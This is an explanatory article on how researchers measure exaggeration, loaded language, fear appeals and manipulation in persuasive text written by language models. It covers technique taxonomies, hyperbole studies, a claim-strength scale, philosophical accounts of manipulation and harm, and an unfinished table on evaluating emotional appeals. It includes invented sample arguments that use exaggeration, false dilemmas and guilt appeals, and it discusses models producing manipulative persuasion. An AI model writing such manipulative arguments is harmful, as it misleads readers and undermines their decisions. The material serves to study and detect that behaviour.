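# Measuring exaggeration and other persuasion techniques in arguments written by language models

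## What is a persuasion technique, and what can be measured in an argument?

A persuasion technique is a recognisable way of wording or arguing that a writer uses to try to move a reader towards a belief or action. Examples include exaggeration, emotionally charged vocabulary and appeals to fear. Teachers of rhetoric have described these techniques since antiquity, and computational linguists have recently marked them phrase by phrase in news articles, parliamentary speeches and social media posts. Researchers can do the same with texts by language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next, and it writes a reply by making such predictions repeatedly.

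The argument below is an invented example of how a language model might reply to a resident who wants a lower speed limit outside a school.

> Every parent in this town knows that Mill Road is a death trap. Drivers speed past the school gates with utter contempt for our children. Police recorded four collisions there last year, and a car doing 20 miles an hour can stop in about half the distance of a car doing 30. On Tuesday the council has two choices: vote for the lower limit, or wait for the first funeral.

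Suppose that the police figure is correct and that the four collisions injured nobody. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*, define 25 techniques, and a coder who worked from their definitions could label the argument like this:

| Words in the argument | Technique | Why the label fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Every parent in this town knows" | Appeal to popularity | The claim gains weight from the suggestion that everybody already agrees |
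| "death trap" | Exaggeration; loaded language | The phrase makes the road sound worse than its record, and it has strong emotional force |
| "utter contempt for our children" | Questioning the reputation; loaded language | The words attack the drivers' moral character in heated terms |
| "two choices" | False dilemma | Speed bumps, cameras and a crossing patrol are also possible |
| "wait for the first funeral" | Appeal to fear | The alternative to the lower limit becomes frightening |

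The sentence about collisions and stopping distances has no label. It gives relevant facts that a reader can examine and reject, which is characteristic of rational persuasion.

Labels often overlap. In a worked example from *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019), the phrase "not looking as though Trump killed his grandma" counts as exaggeration, and "killed his grandma" also counts as loaded language. Piskorski and colleagues expect an appeal to fear to also be a false dilemma when the writer names only two alternatives. The total therefore depends on the counting rule: the Mill Road argument has five techniques if each phrase gets one label, and seven if every label in the table counts.

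### Prompts and kinds of argument

A prompt is the set of instructions that tells a model what task to do (Jose and Greenstadt, 2024, *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?*). The resident's request about Mill Road is an example. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company or developer places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and it may give the model a role or a tone. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) had models rewrite short texts, sometimes with no instruction about persuasion. Changing the persona in the system prompt of LLaMA3, a model from Meta, made the paraphrases written without that instruction substantially more or less persuasive in style, so a score describes a model under particular instructions.

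In this research, an "argument" can be an essay, an article, a turn in a debate or a reply in a chat. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of work from January 2022 to October 2025, covers studies of short cases for a carbon tax or a ban on assault weapons, propaganda articles, live debates against a human opponent, and three-round conversations about candidates for office.

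The kind of text affects which techniques a coder can detect. A straw man replaces an opponent's position with a distorted one that is easier to refute, so a coder can recognize it only by knowing what the opponent said. Piskorski and colleagues found that the straw man, whataboutism and the red herring were among the hardest techniques for annotators to detect, because all three depend on what was said earlier in a discussion. A coder who reads only a single chat reply will miss some of them.

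### From Aristotle to the list of 25

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle identified three means of persuasion in a speech: the character the speaker displays, the emotions the speech stirs in its hearers, and the proof, or apparent proof, in its words. Although he counted emotion among the three, he criticized handbooks that taught only how to arouse pity or anger, and he compared moving a judge this way to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. He defined rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in a given case, so a speaker can practise it well and still fail to persuade, just as a physician can give excellent treatment to a patient who will never recover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle’s Rhetoric*, rhetoric so defined is neutral between true and false positions, although Aristotle thought the true ones easier to argue.

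The modern lists descend directly from an American list of seven "propaganda devices", published in an unsigned article in November 1937. Sproule (2001), in *Authorship and Origins of the Seven Propaganda Devices*, attributes the list to Clyde Miller, a journalist and educator at Columbia University. Miller ran the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which a department-store magnate had funded out of alarm at how vulnerable the public seemed to extremists. Alfred McClung Lee and Elizabeth Briant Lee applied the devices to Father Charles Coughlin's radio speeches in the Institute's *The Fine Art of Propaganda* (1939).

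Name calling gives an idea a bad label, and a glittering generality attaches a "virtue word" such as "democracy" to it. Transfer links an idea to the prestige of something revered, such as a flag or a cross, and a testimonial relies on what a respected or hated person says. In plain folks, the speaker poses as one of the people. Card stacking means selecting facts or falsehoods to make the best or worst possible case, and band wagon is the claim that everybody is doing it. The phrase "our children" in the Mill Road argument is a mild example of plain folks, though the program that wrote it has no children.

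The Lees did not regard every use of a device as a trick. A testimonial might simply emphasize an accurate idea, and they advised setting the device aside and judging the idea on its merits. Teachers took to the scheme, and according to Sproule, an estimated one million schoolchildren were using the Institute's approach within a few years. Social scientists became more critical of it, partly because the categories overlapped, which made them unsuitable for the quantitative content analysis that the political scientist Harold Lasswell was developing. Experimenters who measured attitude change had a more basic objection. They thought the labels "education" and "propaganda" added little, because the size of the change was the same whichever label was applied to the message. They also found that learning the devices did not reliably stop propaganda from changing people's attitudes.

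In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) returned to labelling texts, this time to train computers to do it. Existing lists ranged from Miller's seven devices to the 69 techniques then on Wikipedia. The researchers chose eighteen that occur in journalism and that an annotator can judge from the text alone. They left out card stacking because an annotator would have to look elsewhere to find out which facts a writer had omitted.

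Professional annotators then marked 7,485 instances in 451 news articles, most of them from outlets that a media-rating site classed as propagandistic. Loaded language made up about a third of the instances. Exaggeration and minimisation, which share one label, made up about 8 per cent, and straw men appeared 15 times. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), a competition to build automatic detectors for the eighteen techniques, describes them as ranging from playing on the audience's emotions to logical fallacies.

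Later versions extended this list. A 2021 competition on internet memes used 22 techniques, two of them purely visual. A 2023 scheme for news in several languages had 23, in six groups: attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call, and manipulative wording. *SlavicNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) brought the number to 25 by adding false equivalence and appeal to pity.

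The usual name changed from "propaganda techniques" to "persuasion techniques", and the wider name fits better because the lists include much of the ordinary speech of people who want to win an argument. Under the current definitions, a writer who cites a real expert to settle a point receives the same label, appeal to authority, as one who cites a bogus expert. In the 2026 corpus, 50 per cent of sentences from Bulgarian parliamentary debates and 46 per cent of those from Polish ones contain at least one technique. The presence of a technique does not show that anyone has been dishonest.

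### Four separate measurements

Researchers use different procedures to determine which techniques an argument contains, how persuasive it sounds to a judge, whether its claims are true, and whether it changes anyone's mind.

Human coders can mark the techniques in a text, or a detector can, which is a classifier trained on human labels. Pauli and colleagues measured how persuasive a text sounds without using a list of techniques. They showed people pairs of short texts, an original and a model's rewrite, and asked which one used more persuasive language and whether the difference was marginal, moderate or heavy. Three annotators judged each of 2,697 pairs, and the average of their answers gave a score between −3 and 3. Pauli and colleagues reasoned that people find it much easier to compare two texts than to assign fine-grained categories. However, an average near zero is ambiguous, since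 it can mean that the texts hardly differ or that the annotators disagreed. A language model with suitable instructions can also act as the judge.

Checking whether an argument's claims are true requires evidence from outside the text, such as the police records for Mill Road. To measure whether the argument changes minds, researchers need readers, and normally a comparison with people who did not see it. Noels and colleagues surveyed only studies that report some human response, and excluded work that measures only the properties of a text. In one large experiment they cite, a single message from a language model shifted attitudes to a policy by about 6 percentage points compared with a control group.

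The Mill Road argument shows that one of these measurements can change while the others stay the same. If the police had recorded no collisions, the argument would contain a falsehood, but a coder who had only the text would assign the same labels, and a judge or reader without access to the records would respond as before.

If we next restore the true figure and delete "with utter contempt for our children", the argument loses two labels but keeps the police figure and the stopping distances. A judge might still give it the same score, and a reader convinced by the stopping distances would remain convinced.

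The order of sentences can affect how a judge rates an argument. Moving the collision figures to the start, for example, leaves every label and fact unchanged, but the judge may find the argument more forceful. The new order would not change the votes of councillors who had already made up their minds.

Finally, the same text can affect readers differently, even though its techniques, its facts and the judge's score stay the same. A parent who already supports the lower limit can become only a little more supportive. An undecided neighbour could shift further, and a delivery driver may become more opposed to the proposal.

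Exaggeration is hard to fit into this scheme because it means presenting something as larger, better, worse, more certain or more urgent than the facts support. Calling a road a "death trap" is an exaggeration if nobody has been hurt there, but might be fair if several people die on it each year. A coder who sees only the text has to guess whether the phrase is an exaggeration.

### Why count techniques at all?

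Only an experiment with readers measures influence directly, but the reasons for studying the text instead are largely practical. An experiment needs fresh participants for each new model or topic, while a trained detector can process any number of texts at little cost. Human coding is slower. The 451 articles of 2019 took 395 hours, a little under an hour each. Automatic labels are useful only if they are accurate, however. On six of the eighteen techniques, Jose and Greenstadt found that GPT-4, a leading model of the time, scored 0.16 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed and false labels, while a purpose-built detector scored 0.67.

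Text can also be scored before release, while a developer can still change the model or its system prompt. Pauli and colleagues trained a scoring model partly for this kind of use, so that new language models could be compared in the same way without new annotators.

The remaining reason to label techniques is to help explain why an argument persuades. An experiment might show that the Mill Road argument moved opinion by six points without showing whether the stopping distances or the funeral caused the shift. That distinction matters most to anyone worried about manipulation, since the stopping distances give readers a reason while the funeral scares them. Labels identify the phrases worth testing, which a researcher can then remove one at a time to see how the effect changes.

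The main doubt about counting techniques is that the count may not predict any effect on people, and research on human-written messages gives this some support. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviews 1,149 studies of 30 choices a persuader makes, such as whether to tell a story, whether to stress gains or losses, and whether to mention the other side. Many of the differences were statistically significant, but they were small. For a typical choice, the average correlation with persuasiveness was about 0.10, which corresponds to roughly 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

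A choice that helps on average could still easily backfire the next time, because the prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of another study would fall, included both positive and negative values. Specifying the conditions under which a choice should work did not solve this problem.

Most of these 30 choices are not techniques on the lists of 18 or 25, and two versions of a message can both have a large effect even if the difference between them is small. The review therefore does not show how exaggeration or an appeal to fear affects a reader. But its results make it unsafe to assume that a text with seven techniques persuades better than a text with two.

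## What counts as exaggeration?

An exaggeration goes beyond what the facts support, and a minimisation presents something as smaller or less important than it is. Most researchers would accept these definitions, but they give coders very different instructions for a phrase such as "death trap". Depending on the instructions, a coder may have to decide whether anyone would take the phrase literally, whether the argument depends on it, or how far it departs from a source.

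*Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (Yu, Chen and Wang, 2026) describes a commentator who correctly reports that "markets fell 0.3%" but presents the news as "CATASTROPHIC COLLAPSE—act NOW". A reader who believed the headline would badly overestimate the fall. Whether a coder records an exaggeration, and of what kind, depends on the definition used.

### One label for two directions

The technique lists for news and propaganda put exaggeration and minimisation under a single label. Knowledge4Policy's *Persuasion techniques*, a European Commission glossary, uses the label "maximisation or minimisation" for wording that makes something seem more or less important than it is. Its example is a minimisation in which someone accused of fighting answers that they were just playing.

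A coder who follows this definition marks the overstated phrase, relying mostly on the text and general knowledge. "Catastrophic collapse" is easy to judge because the 0.3% figure is beside it. Without that figure, the coder would need to know or look up how far the markets had fallen.

The joint label also hides the direction of the error. Suppose a model writes a pressure group leaflet that calls a small chemical leak a disaster, and a company statement that calls a large leak a minor incident. Both texts get the same score because each has one instance of the technique, although they would mislead readers in opposite ways.

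*Among Them* (Idziejczak et al., 2025) treats exaggeration and minimisation as separate techniques. In the study, language models played a game in which one player is secretly an impostor, and a separate model labelled what the players said. Exaggeration meant inflating what had happened to strengthen a point or make other players look suspicious. Minimisation meant downplaying an event or one's own involvement in it.

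### A figure of speech that nobody takes literally

People often exaggerate without misleading anyone. For *A Computational Exploration of Exaggeration* (2018), Troiano, Strapparava and colleagues collected 709 examples of hyperbole to train programs to recognise it. Each sentence had to be figurative rather than deceptive, differ from reality in magnitude, and express a positive or negative attitude. "Her morning jog turned into a marathon" qualifies, and so does "I'm ready in no time", which makes a short time even shorter.

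The condition about magnitude separates hyperbole from most metaphors. Hyperbole exaggerates a quality that a thing already has, while a metaphor gives it a quality of a different kind. The exaggerated quality can be measurable, such as the time someone takes when they need "centuries" to get dressed, or subjective, such as the appeal of a bag "to die for". Some expressions are both hyperbole and metaphor. Calling a frightened person "petrified" describes them as turned to stone, which also exaggerates how frightened they are.

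Coders first decided whether each sentence contained hyperbole, and a sentence stayed in the collection if at least three of five said yes. They then marked the words that made it hyperbolic, rewrote the sentence without exaggerating, and classified the scale as measurable or subjective, the situation as possible or impossible, and the expression as conventional or creative.

The rewriting task reflects a theory of how hyperbole works. A listener who hears "I've told you a million times" understands "a lot of times", which is a weaker claim but still a strong one. The philosopher Robert Fogelin described hyperbole as a statement that the speaker expects to be "corrected away from the extreme". Popa-Wyatt argues in *Expressing affect with hyperbole and hyperbolic figures* that speakers use hyperbole for emphasis. They overstate the gap between what happened and what they expected, and so convey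 surprise or another feeling about it.

The market post meets two of the three conditions, since "catastrophic collapse" describes a much larger fall than 0.3 per cent and expresses an obvious attitude. It probably fails the remaining one, because the commentator wants readers to believe the headline and act on it. The same words would meet all three if a trader said them to a colleague after losing a trivial sum.

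Troiano and colleagues deliberately excluded deceptive overstatement, the kind that matters most when a model writes to persuade, so their collection is a poor guide to persuasion. A detector that used their examples would be trained on many sentences like "The house is the size of a postage stamp" and few that a reader might believe.

### A fault in an argument

Kreider (2022) argues in *Argumentative Hyperbole as Fallacy* that exaggeration in an argument often serves as evidence and shouldn't be treated as harmless decoration. If an issue has seriousness *n*, the arguer presents it as having seriousness *n* + *m*, where *m* is the amount of exaggeration. The arguer then claims that anything so serious requires action, and concludes that people should act. An arguer who understates the issue presents its seriousness as *n* − *m* and concludes that nothing need be done.

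The market post fits this pattern:

1. Markets are in a catastrophic collapse.
2. Anyone with money in a collapsing market should act at once.
3. Therefore, you should act now.

If we replace the first premise with "Markets fell 0.3 per cent", the argument no longer supports its conclusion. A coder can test other arguments the same way, by identifying the conclusion, correcting the exaggerated premise, and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

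One objection to calling exaggeration a fallacy is that readers correct the premise for themselves. Snoeck Henkemans, in *The Use of Hyperbole in the Argumentation Stage*, defines hyperbole as obviously exaggerated statements. According to Kreider, she accepts that these can make an argument more forceful but denies that they are fallacious, because nobody should take them literally. Kreider replies with Donald Trump's 2019 claim that the United States faced an "invasion" at its southern border, which Trump used to defend emergency powers to build a wall. An invasion would justify emergency powers, but if listeners took "invasion" to mean "an important problem", the claim would no longer give them a reason to support those powers.

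Kreider's reply is convincing when the conclusion needs the extreme version of the premise, but less so when a moderate version would do. In the Mill Road argument, the case for a lower speed limit might still hold if "death trap" were replaced with "a road with four recorded collisions". If so, "death trap" is still an exaggeration, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

Under Kreider's test, an arguer can exaggerate without knowing that the claim is inflated, since many people sincerely believe the exaggerations they repeat. A coder can therefore apply the test to a language model's arguments without deciding whether the model intends anything.

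His list also covers more than the word "hyperbole" suggests, and several of its types can occur even when every sentence is true. A report of people "killed or injured" can lead readers to take the whole number as deaths, even when nearly all of them were injured. A writer can present one cause among many as the cause, or mention only the worst outcome in a range of forecasts. To find these cases, a coder has to know what the writer left out. Da San Martino and colleagues dropped card stacking from their list for the same reason.

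### A difference between two scores

Exaggeration is easier to identify in science reporting than in most political argument, because there is usually a study to compare the report with. Wright (2022), in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, argues that checking whether a claim is true or false misses the subtle changes that findings undergo on their way to the public. He proposes instead to find two texts that discuss the same information and measure how the information changes between them.

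For findings about cause and effect, researchers can measure the change on a four-step scale of claim strength. The examples here are invented.

| Score | Relationship stated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "We recorded how 2,000 adults travel to work, and their blood pressure" |
| 1 | Correlation | "Adults who walk to work have lower blood pressure" |
| 2 | Conditional cause | "Walking to work may lower blood pressure" |
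| 3 | Direct cause | "Walking to work lowers blood pressure" |

A coder scores the main finding in the study and the matching claim in the report, and subtracts:

difference = score of the report − score of the study

If the study found a correlation (1) and the press release states a direct cause (3), the difference is +2, and the press release exaggerates. A difference of 0 means the claims are equally strong, and a negative difference means the press release understates the finding. The method therefore records the direction of the difference, which the joint label loses. The size of the difference is only a rough guide to how much the press release misleads readers, because the step from 0 to 1 may not mislead them as much as the step from 2 to 3.

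The scale covers only exaggeration about the relationship between two things. "Markets fell 0.3 per cent" and "Markets suffered a catastrophic collapse" both score 0 because neither states such a relationship, so the difference between them is also 0. But if an economist wrote that share prices tend to be lower when interest rates are high, and a newspaper reported that high rates lower share prices, the difference would be +2.

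Several common distortions of science also leave the score unchanged. A reporter could describe a small effect as large, or a result in mice as a result in people, while keeping the same verb. *Inductive Hyperbole*, a page from an online guide to fallacies, covers the broader fault of stating a conclusion more strongly than the observations support. One of its examples is a claim that new findings about moderate drinking "completely upset" all previous assumptions about alcohol and health. The claim gives the new findings too much weight, and a coder would have to compare them with the rest of the research to notice.

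### Checking the facts or checking the wording

Kreider's test and the claim-strength scale both require comparing the text with something outside it. Other methods detect only wording that usually accompanies exaggeration. Yu and colleagues define "rhetorical distortion" as framing that conveys more importance, urgency, novelty or emotional intensity than the underlying information warrants. Their system searches social media posts for markers such as "changes everything" or words in capitals, and a language model reviews the matches. Because the system does not check the underlying information, Yu and colleagues describe their results as rates of distortion signals.

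Under their rules, the market post contains loaded language because it uses "catastrophic" and capitals. Whether it also belongs in their category for inflated importance is debatable, since that requires a claim of outsized importance and not just an intense adjective. The labels would be the same if the markets had fallen by 30 per cent and the headline were a fair description.

Measures based on wording can also miss exaggeration written in a calm tone. "The 0.3 per cent fall shows that investors have lost faith in the economy" is a large claim on thin evidence, but it contains no capitals, alarming adjectives or stock phrases. A model that has learned to write in a measured tone could exaggerate often and still receive a low score.

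Comparing a claim with its source avoids both errors, but many claims have no obvious source, and someone has to find the evidence for those that do. The source may also be exaggerated. If a model faithfully summarises a press release that overstates a study, the summary's difference is 0 when measured against the press release and positive when measured against the study. The benchmark matters even for a plain number. A fall of 0.3 per cent in one day is ordinary for a stock market but would be remarkable for a country's population.

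The news-propaganda definition falls between these approaches. It refers to how things actually are, which implies comparing the text with the facts, but coders usually work from only the article and what they already know. Two coders with different knowledge of road safety or finance can therefore reasonably disagree about the same phrase. How often coders disagree varies widely between techniques.

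### Hard cases

A superlative supported by figures is not an exaggeration if both are correct. Yu and colleagues give the example "largest IPO on record, valued at $3.28T" (an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public), and their rules exclude such statements. Even so, factual superlatives were the main source of false alarms in their category for inflated importance, because "largest" and "first" look the same in honest and exaggerated sentences.

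A correct figure can still be used to exaggerate. Kreider cites an article correctly reporting that non-citizens accounted for 64 per cent of federal arrests in the United States in 2018. But he notes that more than 90 per cent of those arrests were for immigration violations, while readers who worry about crime are mostly thinking of violence. A coder should therefore accept the superlative or statistic as stated, then ask what the argument uses it to prove.

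Troiano and colleagues count the obvious joke "I've told you a million times" as hyperbole. On Kreider's account, it is a fallacy only if some conclusion rests on it, and Yu and colleagues exclude jokes that authors make about themselves. A joke inside a serious argument is harder to classify. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a US congresswoman, spoke of the end of the world as a consequence of inaction on climate change, and later said that she was being sarcastic. Kreider replies that she could have made a literal statement about the harm to many people's lives, but that it would not have conveyed the urgency she wanted. A remark may still support an argument even if the speaker calls it a joke. To test this, a coder can delete the remark and see whether the case for action becomes weaker.

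Suppose an article states that an opposition leader called the 0.3 per cent fall "a catastrophic collapse". If she said it, the sentence is accurate and the exaggeration is hers. Yu and colleagues remove quoted text before they search for markers, so neutral reporting of such a quotation isn't counted as exaggeration. But this method also misses writers who choose the most alarming quotation available and build an argument on it. Language models can easily do this with phrases such as "critics warn of a catastrophe", which may have no identifiable speaker. The sensible rule is to count a quotation when the writer adopts it as a reason, but not when the writer only reports or disputes it.

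A forecast of disaster can be exaggerated and still come true. Coders can't check a prediction against an outcome that hasn't happened yet, so they have to compare it with the evidence available when the writer made it. If engineers put the chance of a dam failing this year at 1 in 100, "The dam could fail this year" is accurate and "The dam will fail this year" is an exaggeration. The second statement is still an exaggeration if the dam does fail, because the writer had no grounds for certainty. Similarly, a commentator who announces a crash after a 0.3 per cent fall has exaggerated even if prices halve the following week.

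Whether a statement counts as exaggeration can depend on how a single word is read. Kreider treats a US congressman's statement that the climate crisis is "an existential threat to all life on Earth" as plain hyperbole, because climate change will not end all life. A defender could answer that a threat is a possibility, not a prediction, so the claim needs only a small chance of the outcome. But "all life" includes microbes deep underground, so the defender would still need evidence that climate change could drive them extinct. A coder who records only "exaggeration: yes" does not show whether the statement overstates how bad the outcome is or how likely it is.

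### Exaggeration and its neighbours

Exaggeration often occurs with other faults, but each can occur alone. The table assumes an ordinary day on which markets fell 0.3 per cent.

| Sentence | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Markets fell sharply today" | Exaggeration | The words are flat, but the fall was small |
| "Markets fell a wretched 0.3 per cent" | Loaded language | The word "wretched" is emotional, but the size is right |
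| "The fall proves that a recession has begun" | Overclaiming | One day's prices cannot establish this |
| "You have until noon to sell" | False urgency | There is no such deadline |
| "Markets rose 0.3 per cent" | Falsehood | The direction is wrong, but nothing is inflated |

Overclaiming is the closest of these to exaggeration, and it counts as exaggeration if the term includes claims that are too certain. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, define it as overstating the scope, exclusivity or certainty of a scientific claim. They had no direct measure of overclaiming, so they used proxies, including a score for how certain each sentence sounded. Across 15,000 paragraphs by six models, that score was unrelated to measures of factual accuracy. Confident wording is therefore weak evidence of overclaiming, because a confident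 claim can also be correct.

The label "appeal to time" marks an appeal to act quickly, and a coder needs further evidence to call the urgency false. Knowledge4Policy's example comes from Martin Luther King's 1963 speech, in which he insisted that the time for racial justice was now. If a real deadline exists, mentioning it gives readers useful information.

Exaggeration and falsehood differ mostly in degree. If markets fell 0.3 per cent, "Markets fell 3 per cent" is false and also inflates the fall tenfold, so a coder could reasonably apply both labels. Idziejczak and colleagues have separate labels for lying (stating falsehoods) and deception (deliberately misleading others). Under their scheme, an impostor who invents an alibi is lying, while one who describes a brief encounter as proof of innocence is exaggerating.

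Some schemes merge several of these faults. In Knowledge4Policy's glossary, "manipulative wording" covers loaded language, obfuscation, repetition, and maximisation or minimisation. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) had language models give each message a single score from 1 to 10 for this category, which they describe as language that is "non-neutral, confusing, exaggerating, loaded, etc." The market post would presumably score high, but a post that gave the correct figure in a stream of insults might too, as might one too vague for anyone to tell what the markets had done.

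*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues, 2025) groups the same techniques differently, putting exaggeration and minimisation with strategies that simplify or distort, and loaded language with emotional appeals. In this scheme, "catastrophic collapse" belongs to both groups because it exaggerates the facts and arouses emotion. A single score for manipulative wording combines the two effects, so it cannot show whether a model has misstated the size of a problem or has only described a real one in emotional language.

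## When does an emotional appeal become manipulation?

Most people would call it manipulation to frighten parents about a safe road, but not to warn them about a dangerous one, even if the warning uses the same words and frightens them just as much. A definition of manipulation therefore has to refer to something besides the emotion, and researchers and philosophers disagree about what.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

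*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) provides the definitions that later evaluations at Google DeepMind build on. It divides influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion relies on incentives too strong to refuse, such as a threat of violence, and exploitation takes unfair advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion shapes a belief or action in a way the person could, at least in theory, resist. It includes rational persuasion and manipulation, and one message can contain both. For example, a fitness coach might explain the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame a client about their body.

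Rationally persuasive and manipulative outputs are both likely to convince people to form, reinforce or change a belief, preference or behaviour. An output is rationally persuasive if it does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it does this by misrepresenting information or exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics (the mental shortcuts people use to decide quickly), in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

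Deception is a special case of manipulation in which the listener acquires a false belief. Telling parents that a child died on Mill Road, where nobody has been hurt, would be deception. Telling a mother that her friends will think less of her unless she signs the petition could be manipulation without deception, because it might be true.

Simon (2026) uses "persuasion" and "manipulation" more narrowly in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. Persuasion means giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, while manipulation works by deceiving them. A headline calling an AI system "persuasive" can therefore mean that it argues well, or only that people changed their minds.

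El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good decisions take relevant emotional information into account. But their list of manipulative strategies includes the "stimulation of negative emotions", with guilt appeals and fearmongering as examples. Fearmongering means exaggerating or inventing dangers, for instance by treating an isolated incident as a trend, so it always involves distortion. A message can stimulate negative emotions without distorting anything, however, and a coder who worked from the list alone would have to mark an honest tornado warning as manipulative. Their definition of manipulation is a better guide than the list, although El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to maintain in practice.

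### Where the philosophers differ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in 2026) begins with ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulation. They include exaggerating an option's advantages, nagging, guilt-tripping and heightening someone's fear. Philosophers have struggled to find a feature that all ten share.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition covers deception well, since a parent who believes a false report of deaths on Mill Road doesn't know that a falsehood has influenced her. It fits nagging and guilt-tripping less well, because they are hard to miss.

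Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator tries to move another person's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal for that person. Ideally, a person attends to beliefs that are true and relevant, and has desires that match what they think there is reason to do. An emotion should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. In one example, Mary has to cancel a picnic, which warrants some disappointment. Paul, who dislikes her, tries to make their friend Peter angry about it instead. Paul tells no lie, but he is trying to produce an emotion that he knows is inappropriate.

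This theory explains guilt trips, which produce undeserved or excessive guilt, but not every kind of pressure. Someone who gives in to a nagging teenager may have no false belief or misplaced emotion and just want the nagging to stop. In 2025, Noggle proposed that pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, so trickery and pressure would both cause a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this explanation will prove convincing.

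Michael Klenk argues that the manipulator's fault is carelessness. On his account, a manipulator uses whatever method works, without caring whether it reveals any reason to do, think or feel as the manipulator wishes. The influence can be entirely open, and the manipulator needn't intend to mislead anyone.

Suppose a campaign group tells a language model to collect as many signatures as possible, and the model writes, "Parents who love their children have already signed." On the hidden-influence view, this may not be manipulation, because the appeal to guilt is open. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether anyone meant to cause guilt that they thought undeserved. On Klenk's account, the group probably is manipulating parents if it never considered whether the sentence gives parents a reason to sign.

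Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill has argued that, for many practical purposes, it matters more to identify the feature that makes people suspect manipulation and ask whether that kind of influence is a problem. This approach suits people who label text, because "inflates the danger" is much easier to check than "manipulates".

### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

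El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two ways influence can harm someone. Process harm comes from how the influence works, because manipulation bypasses or counters a person's reasoning. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the resulting belief or action, such as lost money or an injury.

Rational persuasion causes no process harm on this account, but it can still have bad results. A parent persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal may cause an allergic reaction if nobody knows about the allergy. Conversely, manipulation can leave people better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have acted rightly on balance, but an honest way of helping her would have been better. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum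 argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) that manipulation can cost people money, but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy.

It is less clear whether a failed attempt causes process harm. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, hold that manipulation always causes it, because manipulation disrespects a person's ability to deliberate and tries to subvert it. But if a reader laughs at a claim that Mill Road is killing children and looks up the police record, her reasoning has worked well, so the writer may have wronged her without harming her.

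Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation is typically bad. Shlomo Cohen denies that it is, but he uses the word broadly enough to include the small non-rational influences that put a nervous guest at ease. The claim that manipulation always harms people is plausible only under a narrower definition.

People who evaluate language models can look for process harm in the text, but outcomes depend heavily on the user. Advice to count calories may help one person reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure the two harms separately in their experiments, using the frequency of manipulative cues as a proxy for process harm and changes in belief or behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm. Both proxies are inexact, because a cue may have no effect on the reader and a changed belief may be an improvement.

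### Accurate and distorted, calm and emotional

The four invented sentences below are about Mill Road, where police recorded four collisions last year and nobody was injured.

| | Unemotional wording | Emotional wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate facts** | "Police recorded four collisions on Mill Road last year, none of which caused an injury." | "Picture your own child at the kerb on Mill Road. There were four collisions there last year, and thank God nobody was hurt." |
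| **Distorted facts** | "Police data show that collisions on Mill Road regularly result in serious injury." | "Mill Road is killing our children, and yours could be next." |

The accurate emotional sentence is meant to worry parents, but it also includes the fact that nobody was hurt, which weakens the case for a lower limit. Parents can compare their worry with the record and decide that it is excessive.

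The false claim that begins "Police data show" is written like a council report. It uses no loaded language and doesn't appeal to anyone's feelings, and a reader who trusts official prose might question it less than a slogan.

"Mill Road is killing our children" is a distorting emotional appeal, because the fear depends on deaths that never happened. If we correct the claim to "four collisions and no injuries", most of the reason for the fear disappears. Changing only the tone would leave readers just as misinformed.

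Accurate, unemotional text can still be manipulative. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a speaker who uses technical terms that the audience can't understand. They class this as manipulation that only looks like rational persuasion, because the audience can't examine the reasons.

### A framework for judging emotional appeals

In the table, the facts are either accurate or distorted, but emotional appeals can be more or less justified. In *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation*, Chen and Eger (2026) built what they believe is the first dataset for judging how well the context of an argument justifies its emotional appeal. People read an argument beside a passage of context, applied four criteria, and then gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

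| Criterion | What people judged | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Logical support | How far the context supports or opposes the argument | −3 to +3 |
| Emotion-type fit | Whether the kind of emotion, such as fear or pity, suits the situation | 1 to 5 |
| Evidential proportionality | Whether the strength of the appeal matches the severity of the situation | 1 to 5 |
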